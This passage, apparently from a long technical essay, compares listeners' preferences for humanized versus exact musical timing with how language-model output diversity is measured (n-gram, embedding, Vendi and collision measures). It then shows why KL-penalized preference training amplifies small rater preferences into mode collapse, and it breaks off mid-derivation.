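Timing in a band is more complex than one player's drift because musicians also adjust to each other. Okano, Kondoh and colleagues (2025), in *Coupled-oscillator-humanizer revealed possible ensemble players' ability to discriminate cross-correlation structures*, simulated two drummers tapping together, each correcting for the other's last stroke. They then shuffled the order of the time differences between the players, which kept the sizes of the differences but meant they no longer reflected any adjustment. After examples and practice with feedback, 181 people judged which recordings were human-like. People who had played in ensembles called the coordinated version human-like about five percentage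 points more often than the shuffled one. For everyone else the gap was under one point, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

At least when they hear only snare taps, people can hardly detect the interaction between players that some of the jazz listeners had thought important to swing. Okano and colleagues tested only whether people could tell the versions apart, not whether they enjoyed the coordinated one more.

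### Expressive timing in classical piano

Classical pianists use timing to shape the music on a larger scale, for instance by slowing down at the end of a phrase. Evening out the timing removes part of the interpretation.

In a study published in 2011, Bhatara, Levitin and colleagues tested what happens when this shaping is reduced or exaggerated. According to McGill Reporter's *Measuring how musicians communicate emotion*, the pianist Thomas Plaunt played a Chopin nocturne on a Disklavier, a piano that records how each key moves and can play the performance back. The researchers then made versions ranging from 0% expressive, a mechanical average, to 100%, the original performance. A note that Plaunt held 20% longer than average would be 10% longer in the 50% version. In the versions at 125% and 150%, his long notes were even longer and his loud notes even louder.

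Both musicians and non-musicians rated the original as the most emotional and the averaged version as the least, according to the Star-Advertiser's *To tug hearts, music first must tickle the neurons*. Exaggerating the variation didn't make the music sound more emotional than the original. *Dynamic Emotional and Neural Responses to Music Depend on Performance Expression* describes the ratings as rising steadily with the amount of variation.

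This result favors human timing much more than anything in the jazz and funk experiments, and it holds for people without musical training. But the versions changed loudness together with timing, so the gain can't be credited to timing alone. Listeners rated how emotional each version sounded, and a person can find a performance more emotional without liking it more. Scaling a performance also scales everything in it, including small accidental errors in the pianist's timing.

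Another experiment suggests that listeners expect less expressive timing than pianists usually provide. Repp (1998), in *The Detectability of Local Deviations from a Typical Expressive Timing Pattern*, had musically trained listeners try to detect small timing changes in the opening of Chopin's Etude in E major. In earlier tests with metronomic versions, listeners had noticed changes more easily at some points in the music than at others, which Repp took as a sign that they expected certain notes to be longer or shorter. When he instead altered a version with typical expressive timing at full strength, these biases reversed, as if the timing now varied more than listeners expected.

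Repp's listeners weren't rating anything, so this doesn't contradict the ratings of Plaunt's performance. A pianist might move people partly by doing more than they expect. So the version closest to listeners' expectations may not be the one they find most expressive.

Repp also studied performances made by averaging the timing of many pianists playing the same piece. Unlike the mechanical 0% version, an average keeps the slowing and speeding that the pianists have in common, but it cancels what is peculiar to each of them. Later researchers usually cite his 1997 experiments as finding that listeners rated the average performance highly for quality but low for individuality.

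The averaged performance still has within-work variation, since it slows down wherever most pianists do. It lacks the differences between pianists, which correspond to between-output variation in a model. Raters asked only which of two performances was better would have no reason to mark the average down for lacking those differences. The pattern resembles typicality bias in judgements of text. This doesn't show that good performances have to sound average. Repp concluded from a study of recorded piano performances that very different patterns of timing and dynamics are acceptable for the same music, as long as more important qualities, such as texture and tone, are present.

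### A jazz trio and some hip-hop loops

In *The Tight-interlocked Rhythm Section*, Hofmann, Wesolowski and Goebl (2017) recorded a saxophonist in trios with every pairing of two bassists and three drummers. The musicians played together in one room, without the quantized backing track used in the jazz piano experiment, and the metronome stopped once they had the tempo. All the trios sped up.

The researchers then scaled the timing deviations in the bass and drums in steps of 20%, from none to double the original. They measured deviations from the trio's own smoothed pulse, so even the version with no deviation kept the trio's tempo changes. Twenty-six listeners, most of them professional musicians or dancers, moved a slider while the music played and stopped at the timing they preferred. One dropped out partway through.

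On average, listeners chose deviations 27.5% smaller than the original in recordings with one bassist and 47.3% smaller with the other, who had played further behind the pulse. A note originally 20 ms late would become about 14.5 ms or 10.5 ms late. With the saxophone audible, listeners settled closer to the original timing, perhaps because they paid less attention to the bass and drums. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the unedited saxophone may instead have fitted best with the rhythm section as originally played.

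Hofmann and colleagues conclude that listeners like a tight rhythm section that still differs from a computer's. The evidence that listeners prefer tighter timing than the original is convincing, but the averages are weak evidence that they prefer some deviation to exact timing. If half the listeners had chosen exact timing and half the original, the average would be deviations 50% smaller than the original's, a setting nobody had picked. The slider also offered only nine of the eleven versions at a time. On some trials it stopped at deviations 60% or 80% smaller than the original's, so listeners who wanted exact timing couldn't choose it.

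The Durham study of hip-hop by Alton and colleagues included fully quantized versions. Musicians preferred slightly loose drums and non-musicians preferred exact ones, but with 17 musicians and 16 non-musicians, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Each person heard only one version of each track, so the musicians gave each version at most about 25 ratings across all six tracks.

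The Durham students split each drum loop into single hits and shifted every hit by a random amount, most of them by a little and a few by a lot, so they didn't use the timing of real hip-hop drummers either. They acknowledge that their random shifts lacked the relationship between a drummer's early and late notes. If the musicians' preference is real, it is for the same sort of independent errors that the Göttingen singers liked less.

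Alton and colleagues also describe an honours thesis by Winquist (2024), in which musicians chose between quantized and unquantized recordings. Quantizing didn't improve the groove, and some tracks grooved less after it. Some of the artists were well known, so listeners may have recognized the music or expected loose timing from them.

### Deviations that listeners can predict

Much of the conflict disappears if we separate systematic deviations from unsystematic ones. A deviation is systematic if you could predict it from the note's place in the music, as when a soloist comes in late on every downbeat or a pianist slows at the end of every phrase. Unsystematic deviation is the scatter that remains after these habits are removed.

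Systematic deviations that reflect a piece's structure or belong to its style can raise ratings. Late downbeats are typical of swing, and Plaunt's variations in timing and loudness are part of his interpretation of Chopin. Unsystematic deviations mostly don't help. When Datseris and colleagues removed only the unsystematic deviations, swing ratings rose slightly. This suggests that the jazz musicians who credit timing with making music swing are right, although they may be wrong about which deviations do it.

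However, regularity alone does not make listeners like a deviation. Frühauf, Kopiez and Platz delayed the snare by 25 ms on every backbeat, which made it as predictable as a late downbeat, and their listeners disliked it. The reason may be that a displaced snare conveys neither structure nor style, but that explanation requires evidence of which deviations are meaningful before looking at the ratings. Otherwise, "meaningful" could just mean whatever listeners happened to like. Such evidence exists for late downbeats, a habit found in hundreds of solos.

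Davies, Gouyon and colleagues had similar evidence for their deviations, which imitated real styles, but their listeners still preferred exact timing in nearly every case. These results count against the distinction, unless listeners preferred exact timing because the rhythms sounded synthetic.

Correlated timing errors can't be predicted from the score, but they aren't purely random either, since each one resembles its neighbours. The choir singers preferred them to independent errors, but nobody has tested them against exact timing in the same song. Preferences also vary within a style. Alton and colleagues cite interviews by Danielsen and colleagues in which several hip-hop producers strongly preferred unquantized recording, some of whom even used deliberately flawed playing, while others wanted a steadier, quantized rhythm.

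A direct test would remove the habits from one version of a performance and the scatter from another, then compare both with the original and with a fully exact version. None of these experiments did that. Nelias and colleagues removed the scatter from every version they played, while Bhatara and colleagues reduced scatter and habits together.

Including ordinary listeners would also be important, because they seem to hear some kinds of systematic deviation much better than other kinds. People without musical training noticed when Plaunt's playing lost its shape. Many amateur musicians couldn't hear a 30 ms shift in a soloist's downbeats, though professionals rated the shift as a clear improvement. A music generator trained on the general public's ratings might therefore learn to slow down at the end of a phrase but never learn to play late on the beat.

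## How variation is measured in performances and in generated outputs

Hennig and colleagues' two humanized versions of a pop song had timing errors with the same standard deviation, yet choir singers preferred one of them. Measures of generated text have a similar limitation because each reduces a set of outputs to a single number, which can stay the same when things people would notice change.

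### Timing, pitch and duration

Suppose a performance has $N$ notes and note $n$ deviates from the grid by $d_n$. Three numbers summarize the deviations: the mean offset $\bar d$, the standard deviation $s$ and the correlation $r$ between successive deviations.

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d_n \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(d_n-\bar d)^2} \qquad r = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}(d_n-\bar d)(d_{n+1}-\bar d)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}(d_n-\bar d)^2}$$

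The mean offset is positive for a musician who plays behind the beat on average. The standard deviation is how far the notes typically fall from that average. The correlation between successive errors is near 0 if they are independent, and closer to 1 if late notes tend to follow late notes.

The mean offset and standard deviation can mislead. A soloist who plays every downbeat 30 ms late and every offbeat exactly on time has a mean offset of 15 ms and a standard deviation of 15 ms, which suggests fairly loose playing even though the timing is perfectly regular. A player whose notes scatter at random around a 15 ms lag could have the same two figures. The correlation distinguishes the two players, since it is close to −1 for the soloist and near 0 for the other. Measuring downbeats and offbeats separately also shows the soloist's regularity, because the downbeats then have an offset of 30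 ms and no spread.

The choice of grid matters for the same reason. A grid based on a player's own average note positions, like the one Datseris and colleagues used, hides any steady lag.

Variation in speech is usually measured as the variance of pitch and of duration. Pitch is best measured in semitones, because listeners hear ratios of frequencies. A voice moving between 100 and 120 Hz covers about 3.2 semitones, and so does one moving between 200 and 240 Hz, although its range in hertz is twice as wide. For durations, dividing the standard deviation of syllable lengths by their mean keeps slow speech from looking more varied just because every syllable is longer. Neither measure depends on where the variation falls, so a synthetic voice that raised its pitch on random words could have the same pitch variance as a good actor.

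### Four different takes and four copies

All of these figures describe one recording at a time, so they leave out differences between recordings. For example, a music generator could produce four takes of a four-note phrase, each with one note 30 ms early and the other three 10 ms late.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Note 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | −30 ms | +10 ms | +10 ms | +10 ms |
| Take B | +10 ms | −30 ms | +10 ms | +10 ms |
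| Take C | +10 ms | +10 ms | −30 ms | +10 ms |
| Take D | +10 ms | +10 ms | +10 ms | −30 ms |

Every take has a mean offset of 0 and a standard deviation of 17.3 ms. Any two takes have the same offset on two notes and differ by 40 ms on the other two, so they differ by an average of 20 ms per note.

A second generator produces take A four times. Each copy has a standard deviation of 17.3 ms, but the difference between takes is zero. The two generators have equal within-work variation, but only the first has between-output variation. Pooling all sixteen notes doesn't reveal this, because the standard deviation is 17.3 ms in both cases. Averaging the takes before measuring them is worse, because each note in the first set is early once and late three times, so the deviations cancel and the average take has exact timing.

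### Different words and different meanings

The simplest measures for text count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. A joke of ten different words contains nine 2-grams. Five copies contain 45, but only nine are different, so distinct-2 is 0.2.

This ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, because common phrases recur. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for length. Karouzos and colleagues calculate the measure as

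$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

where $U$ is the number of different n-grams, $T$ is the total number and $V$ is the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is the number of different items to expect from $T$ random draws out of $V$. They average the result over sequences of one to five tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model works with.

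EAD is a lexical measure, so it can be high when a model keeps making the same point in new words. "The drummer came in late" and "the percussionist entered behind the beat" have no two-word sequence in common. Semantic measures are meant to catch this kind of repetition. An embedding model turns each text into a vector $e_i$, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Karouzos and colleagues use a model from the Sentence-BERT family and report the average distance between all pairs of the $K$ outputs:

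$$D_{\mathrm{SBERT}} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A value near 0 means the outputs are very similar in meaning, and a value near 1 means they are very different. Lexical and semantic measures can move in opposite directions, as they did for Olmo 3's stories.

Two answers can also be close in topic and still disagree. "The concert is on Friday" and "the concert isn't on Friday" would probably have similar embeddings. Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier that estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, average over both directions and all pairs, and subtract the result from 1. A score near 0 means that the outputs imply one another, near 1 that they are logically unrelated, and above 1 that they contradict one another on balance.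 On a contested political question, a high score doesn't show whether the model offers several points of view or is incoherent. The classifier was also built for single sentences, so longer outputs have to be compared sentence by sentence in order, which is crude for stories.

### The Vendi score

Ecologists often express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species, which is lower than the actual number when a few species dominate. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted this idea to outputs that can be partly alike. For $n$ outputs, they build a table $K$ of the similarities between all pairs, with 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely dissimilar ones. The score is

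$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

where $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. These are non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If the outputs fall into groups of identical items and the groups have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the total. A model that tells one joke nine times and a completely different one once has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of 1.38. Ten copies of one joke score 1, and ten unrelated jokes score 10. Two jokes with a similarity of 0.5 count as about 1.75 jokes.

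The score also works for music. If the similarity of two takes is the share of notes with the same timing, any two of the four different takes have a similarity of 0.5. The set of four different takes scores about 2.9, and the set of four copies scores 1.

Friedman and Dieng argue that their Vendi score avoids two weaknesses of average distance, one of which is that average distance levels off as the number of groups grows. If a large set of outputs divides evenly into $m$ unrelated groups, the average distance is about $1-1/m$, or 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 for two, four and eight groups. The Vendi scores for the same sets are 2, 4 and 8.

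The other weakness is that average similarity can miss differences in how features are combined. Suppose half of a model's stories are set at sea and end sadly, while the other half are set in a city and end happily. A second model produces all four combinations of setting and ending equally often. If the similarity of two stories is the share of these two features they have in common, the average similarity is 0.5 for both models, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second.

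Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets of 10,000 items. They varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were from one another. Each measure had to rank five datasets in the right order. Average distance did well on simulated data but only about half as well on sentences from Wikipedia, and the Vendi score and several others did better on both. Su and colleagues therefore advise against using average distance, despite its popularity. (Its results did vary a good deal with the embedding model.)

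None of the 21 measures responded to just one of the three properties. So a lower score after training could mean that a model has dropped some topics, now favors one of them, or covers topics that are more alike than before.

The Vendi score also can't exceed the number of outputs, so a score from 16 samples isn't comparable with one from 100. Karouzos and colleagues calculate the score from the same embeddings as their average distance, and they point out that agreement between the two measures doesn't independently confirm either one.

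### Collisions and a human target

None of these scores includes a standard for how much variation there should be. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, build one in. They start from the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide. If a distribution $\pi$ gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi(y)$, this is

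$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

The collision ratio compares the model's distribution $q$ with a target distribution $p$, such as the answers of a human population:

$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. If 60% of survey respondents say yes and 40% say no, the collision probability, or the chance that two random respondents agree, is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. A model that says yes 95% of the time has a collision probability of 0.905 and a ratio of $0.905/0.52=1.74$. A model that says yes and no equally often has a ratio of 0.96, so it is slightly more varied than the respondents.

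Models miss the target in both directions. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models before any further training on human answers. On survey questions, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios for all four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

A model can have a ratio of 1 even if it gives answers in the wrong proportions. If it said yes 40% of the time and no 60%, it would get the majority answer wrong and still score exactly 1.

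Exact matching is also useless for long texts, because two stories almost never coincide word for word. Skobelev and colleagues therefore replace the probability of a match with the average similarity of two outputs. The result then depends on the choice of similarity measure as much as the Vendi score does. The two approaches are closely related. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures, and with exact matching, the member of order 2 is $1/C$. This member gives less weight to rare outputs than the original Vendi score, so the model with one favorite joke and one rare one scores 1.22 instead of 1.38.

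### Features of style

Two texts can make the same point in different words and still have the same rhythm and sentence structure. Researchers measure style by counting features that depend little on topic and comparing their rates between texts or groups of writers. These features include syntax templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech (such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, noun), and grammatical forms such as passives, participial clauses and nouns made from verbs.

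Complexity is a third kind of feature. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, use five measures of it, four for vocabulary and one for sentence structure:

- the Simpson index, the probability that two words drawn at random from a text are the same;
- Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choice of words is;
- the type–token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total;
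- the number of words that occur only once;
- the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject.

They calculate each feature within every text, then measure how much texts from the same month differ by taking the feature's variance across them. After ChatGPT's release, the average values of these features rose while their variance across texts fell.

Some of these features depend on length as well as style. Longer texts usually have a lower type–token ratio and contain more words that occur only once. A writing assistant could reduce the variance of both just by making everyone's texts the same length, so lengths are worth checking before interpreting a fall in variance as a loss of individual style. The five features also don't measure which words people use, so the variance might hardly change if every writer adopted the same phrase.

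### Reference points

How much variation a trained model appears to have lost depends on what it is compared with. Suppose its stories have a Vendi score of 3, the base model's stories score 7, and stories by different people score 4. The trained model has lost more than half of the base model's variation, but it is only a quarter below the human writers. Some of the base model's extra variety may come from stories that stray from the prompt, and losing those would be an improvement.

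Comparing a model with its base model shows what training changed, but not whether the earlier amount of variation was desirable. Human writers are a more natural standard, though researchers must choose which humans to use. They usually compare many answers from one model with one answer each from many people, but one person who answered the same prompt fifty times would also repeat themselves. A crowd is the right comparison if millions of people will use the same model, while a single author may be a fairer one for judging the model as a writer. For survey simulation, the comparison has to be with the population the model stands in for.

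Zhu, Zhang and colleagues note in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) that collecting reference texts takes time and can introduce bias. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) criticizes the common practice of comparing one AI-generated text with one human-written text. However good the human text is, this comparison can't show whether a model's outputs resemble each other.

### Variety that consists of mistakes

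If a model gives sixteen different answers to an arithmetic problem, at least fifteen are wrong. Training that removes the wrong answers will lower most diversity scores without removing any variation worth keeping.

Karouzos and colleagues measure diversity in two ways to separate narrowing among valid answers from the removal of mistakes. $D_a$ is the average embedding distance among all 16 outputs for a prompt, and $D_c$ is the same measure for the correct outputs only, provided there are at least two. If training lowered $D_a$ from 0.30 to 0.10 and $D_c$ from 0.15 to 0.09, for example, the total fall would be 0.20 and the fall among correct outputs would be 0.06. By this method, 30% of the total fall would be narrowing among valid answers, and the rest would come from removing mistakes.

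The method needs a way to check answers, and only six of the fifteen tasks had one. Those six covered mathematics, programming and instructions with verifiable constraints. No comparable check exists for stories or for a pianist's timing.

A quality score can replace an answer key. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) includes each item's quality score in the diversity measure. This makes sense when quality is defined independently, such as by how well a molecule binds to its target. If the scores come from the same kind of ratings that trained the model, the measure is circular. A story that raters mark down for being odd would add little to measured diversity, even if it was the kind of variation that training had removed.

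### Agreement with human judgement

People can check these measures by sorting outputs themselves. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026), participants and language models wrote one-sentence hypotheses about odd situations, such as stars disappearing one by one from the night sky. The check used ten batches of 20 answers, one for each combination of two tasks and five ways of producing answers. Three annotators, who didn't know where the answers came from, grouped those that expressed the same or a very similar hypothesis. The average number of groups was the human measure of diversity.

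| Source of the answers | Groups found by people | Vendi score | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 7.50 | 6.06 | 0.90 |
| One model | 1.83 | 1.82 | 0.44 |
| Ten models with assigned personas | 7.17 | 5.46 | 0.91 |
| People given one model's ideas | 7.67 | 5.72 | 0.86 |
| People given ideas from ten models with personas | 8.50 | 6.62 | 0.89 |

Across the ten batches, the Vendi score had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.92 with the human counts, compared with 0.39 for distinct word pairs. Nguyen and colleagues' own measure, an average distance between embeddings, also reached 0.92. The annotators agreed fairly well on which batches were varied, with an average correlation of 0.81 between their counts.

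This is good evidence that embedding-based measures can detect a severe collapse in ideas, but weaker evidence that they can detect small differences. With ten batches, a correlation of 0.92 is compatible with a true value of roughly 0.7. Counting word pairs also easily picked out the single model (0.44 against about 0.9 for the rest) and failed only to rank the other four sources. The annotators sorted by meaning, which favors semantic measures.

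Nguyen and colleagues' good result for average distance seems to conflict with Su and colleagues' advice. The range of diversity in each study may explain much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' batches ranged from about two groups to eight or nine, and average distance changes a lot over that range. Su and colleagues varied the number of categories from 10 to 50. For evenly sized, unrelated groups, that would raise the average distance only from 0.90 to 0.98, leaving little room to rank the datasets correctly. If so, average distance is adequate for finding a model that gives everyone the same joke, but not for comparing two models that each produce dozens of different jokes.

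Larger validation studies are hard to run because, as Su and colleagues point out, human judgements of diversity are expensive, practical only for small sets of texts, and sensitive to other things, such as writing quality. Nguyen and colleagues tested single-sentence hypotheses, so their result may not hold for whole stories. Their annotators also judged only which answers expressed the same idea, not whether they valued having more than one.

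## Why a small preference can remove most variation

Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and raters choose style A over style B in 55% of comparisons. If a developer trains the model on those choices with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal model uses style A 88% of the time. This happens even if the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, because the training objective amplifies small preferences. It is less certain how much of the narrowing in real models this explains.

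### The optimum of KL-penalized training

For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

To find its maximum, multiply the reference model's probability for each output by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by a constant $Z$ so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

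Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\ln[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)] + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the model in training, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. (The reward term in DPO's loss comes from the same expression for $r(y)$, so DPO has the same optimum in theory.)

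In words, the best possible model starts from the reference model's probabilities and boosts each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For any two outputs, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

The same equation holds for whole styles, as long as all the outputs in a style earn the same reward.

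### From 55% of choices to 88% of outputs

When raters choose style A over the other style 55% of the time, A's fitted reward is higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. The two styles start at even odds, so at β = 0.1 the odds become $e^{0.20/0.1}$, about 7.4 to 1, and 88% of outputs are in style A. The chance that two outputs share a style rises from 50% to 79%. The effective number of styles, which is one divided by that chance, falls from 2 to about 1.26. (The original Vendi score falls to 1.44.) At β = 0.05, the odds are about 55 to 1, 98% of outputs are in style A, and the effective number of styles is 1.04.

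Dividing the reward gap by β has the same effect as raising the raters' odds to the power 1/β, so β = 0.1 raises them to the tenth power. The table shows the share of A at the optimum when both styles start equally common.

| Raters choosing A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

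*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough to cause it. The paper also shows that the model reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the reference model produces both options equally often. If the reference model uses style A 90% of the time and raters choose B 60% of the time, the optimal model at β = 1 still uses A 86% of the time.

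Matching the raters' split isn't always a good goal. If 80% of raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one, nobody wants a model to give the wrong one 20% of the time. Matching makes the most sense when both outputs are good and people differ in taste.

The β values in the table also assume that rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. If a developer divides every reward by ten, β = 0.1 has the effect of β = 1. Xiao and colleagues point out that trained reward models are often inaccurate, and that β can then help correct the scale. A published β therefore doesn't determine on its own how much a model will narrow.

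### Does collapse follow from the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that correct optimization should produce diversity collapse under common settings, although researchers often blame poor reward models or poor optimization. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 between two outputs that were equally likely before training makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

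*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that seems to contradict this. It shows that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. Both results are correct, because an output with a probability of one in $10^{43}$ meets that condition even though no user would ever see it.

When two outputs have equal rewards, such as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, the exponential factor is the same for both. A solution that starts out 15 times as likely as the other is therefore still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

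GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by rewarding a small language model equally for answering 1 or 2. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favored from the start. Their formula predicts that the ratio of 1s to 2s at the optimum is the same as before training, so the model collapsed more than predicted unless it gave almost only 1s to begin with.

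Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, the log odds of output $i$ against output $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an output's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the current average. Say the model answers 1 half the time, 2 in 30% of cases, and something wrong in the other 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have $a = 0.2$. The two terms are 0.10 and 0.06, and the more common answer pulls ahead although the rewards are equal. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because $a$ shrinks toward zero. This theorem leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the ratio back toward the reference model's. With a weak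 penalty, though, developers may stop training long before that pull has much effect.

The obvious reply to GX-Chen and colleagues is to use a larger β, which sometimes works. We can add a third style, C, to the example, which loses to B in 82% of comparisons, with all three styles equally common at the start.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| β = 0.3 | 66% | 34% | 0.2% |
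| β = 0.1 | 88% | 12% | almost 0% |

At β = 0.3 the model almost never produces the bad style but still uses both good ones, because the gap in quality is much larger than the gap in taste. If raters disliked C only slightly more than B, no value of β would remove C and keep B.

A larger β also preserves the reference model's imbalances. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one group of outputs had a reward of 1.0, and another had a reward of 0.75 but was almost seven times as likely at the start. The two groups are equally likely at the optimum only when β is about 0.13. As β falls below that value, the higher-reward outputs replace the initially common ones as the more likely group.

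Some developers adjust β during training instead of fixing it. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β to stay near it. This limits the model's total movement, but dropping one of two equally common styles adds only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the divergence. And if rewards barely differ, β keeps falling until the model has moved as far as the target allows.

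The other option is to change the rewards, which is how MARA, the remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues, works. So their claim is conditional, despite the title of their paper. The objective leads to collapse when β is small compared with the differences in reward, or when the reference model is already lopsided.

### One score for a divided audience

Each output gets a single score, which doesn't show how much listeners disagree. The optimum is therefore 88% A whether every listener finds A slightly better or 55 of 100 mildly prefer it and the other 45 strongly dislike it.

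If everyone slightly prefers A, little is lost apart from the variety itself. The result is bad for the divided audience. If A is worth one point more than B to each of the 55 who prefer A, and B is worth ten points more than A to each of the 45 who prefer B, then B is better by almost four points on average. A 55:45 mix wouldn't serve these listeners well either, since everyone would often get the wrong style. The model would need information about who is listening to give each person the right one.

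*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls a rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This seriously hurts students who need the money, while making the chatbot only slightly more convenient for the majority.

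One proof shows that no method can always recover the average benefit of each output from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons record which output someone prefers, but not by how much. The learned rewards do rank outputs by average benefit if individual differences are random and follow the same distribution for every output. This condition is plausible for careless errors, but not for a style that some people like and others dislike.

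The reward model instead learns to rank outputs by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each output by its average probability of winning a comparison against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare all pairs equally often.

This can work against the majority too. Suppose 55 of 100 listeners rank three takes of a song A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. B loses to A but always beats C, so it has the highest average win rate, 72.5%, and gets the highest reward. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives B a reward about 0.53 higher than A's. If A and B start out equally likely, training at β = 0.1 would make B about 200 times as likely as A, although most listeners prefer A. Without C in the comparisons, A would be 7.4 times as likely as B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)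 lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

Preference data does contain evidence of disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give a range of possible scores for each response, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and only 53% when they mixed the two without marking which was which. An ordinary reward model would have given a single score per response, with no indication that the raters were judging different qualities.

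Readers of fiction also differ in ways that an average would hide. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) fitted a separate preference model to each of 101 people who had rated human and AI stories. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly people without literary training, cared mainly about readability and rich language, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes and emotions developed. However, the critics and lay readers had mostly rated different texts on different questions, so some of the division may come from the datasets.

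### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang and colleagues blame the raters' choices as well as the objective. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha\,\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how well the output does its task. The logarithm of its probability under the base model stands for how typical the text is, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

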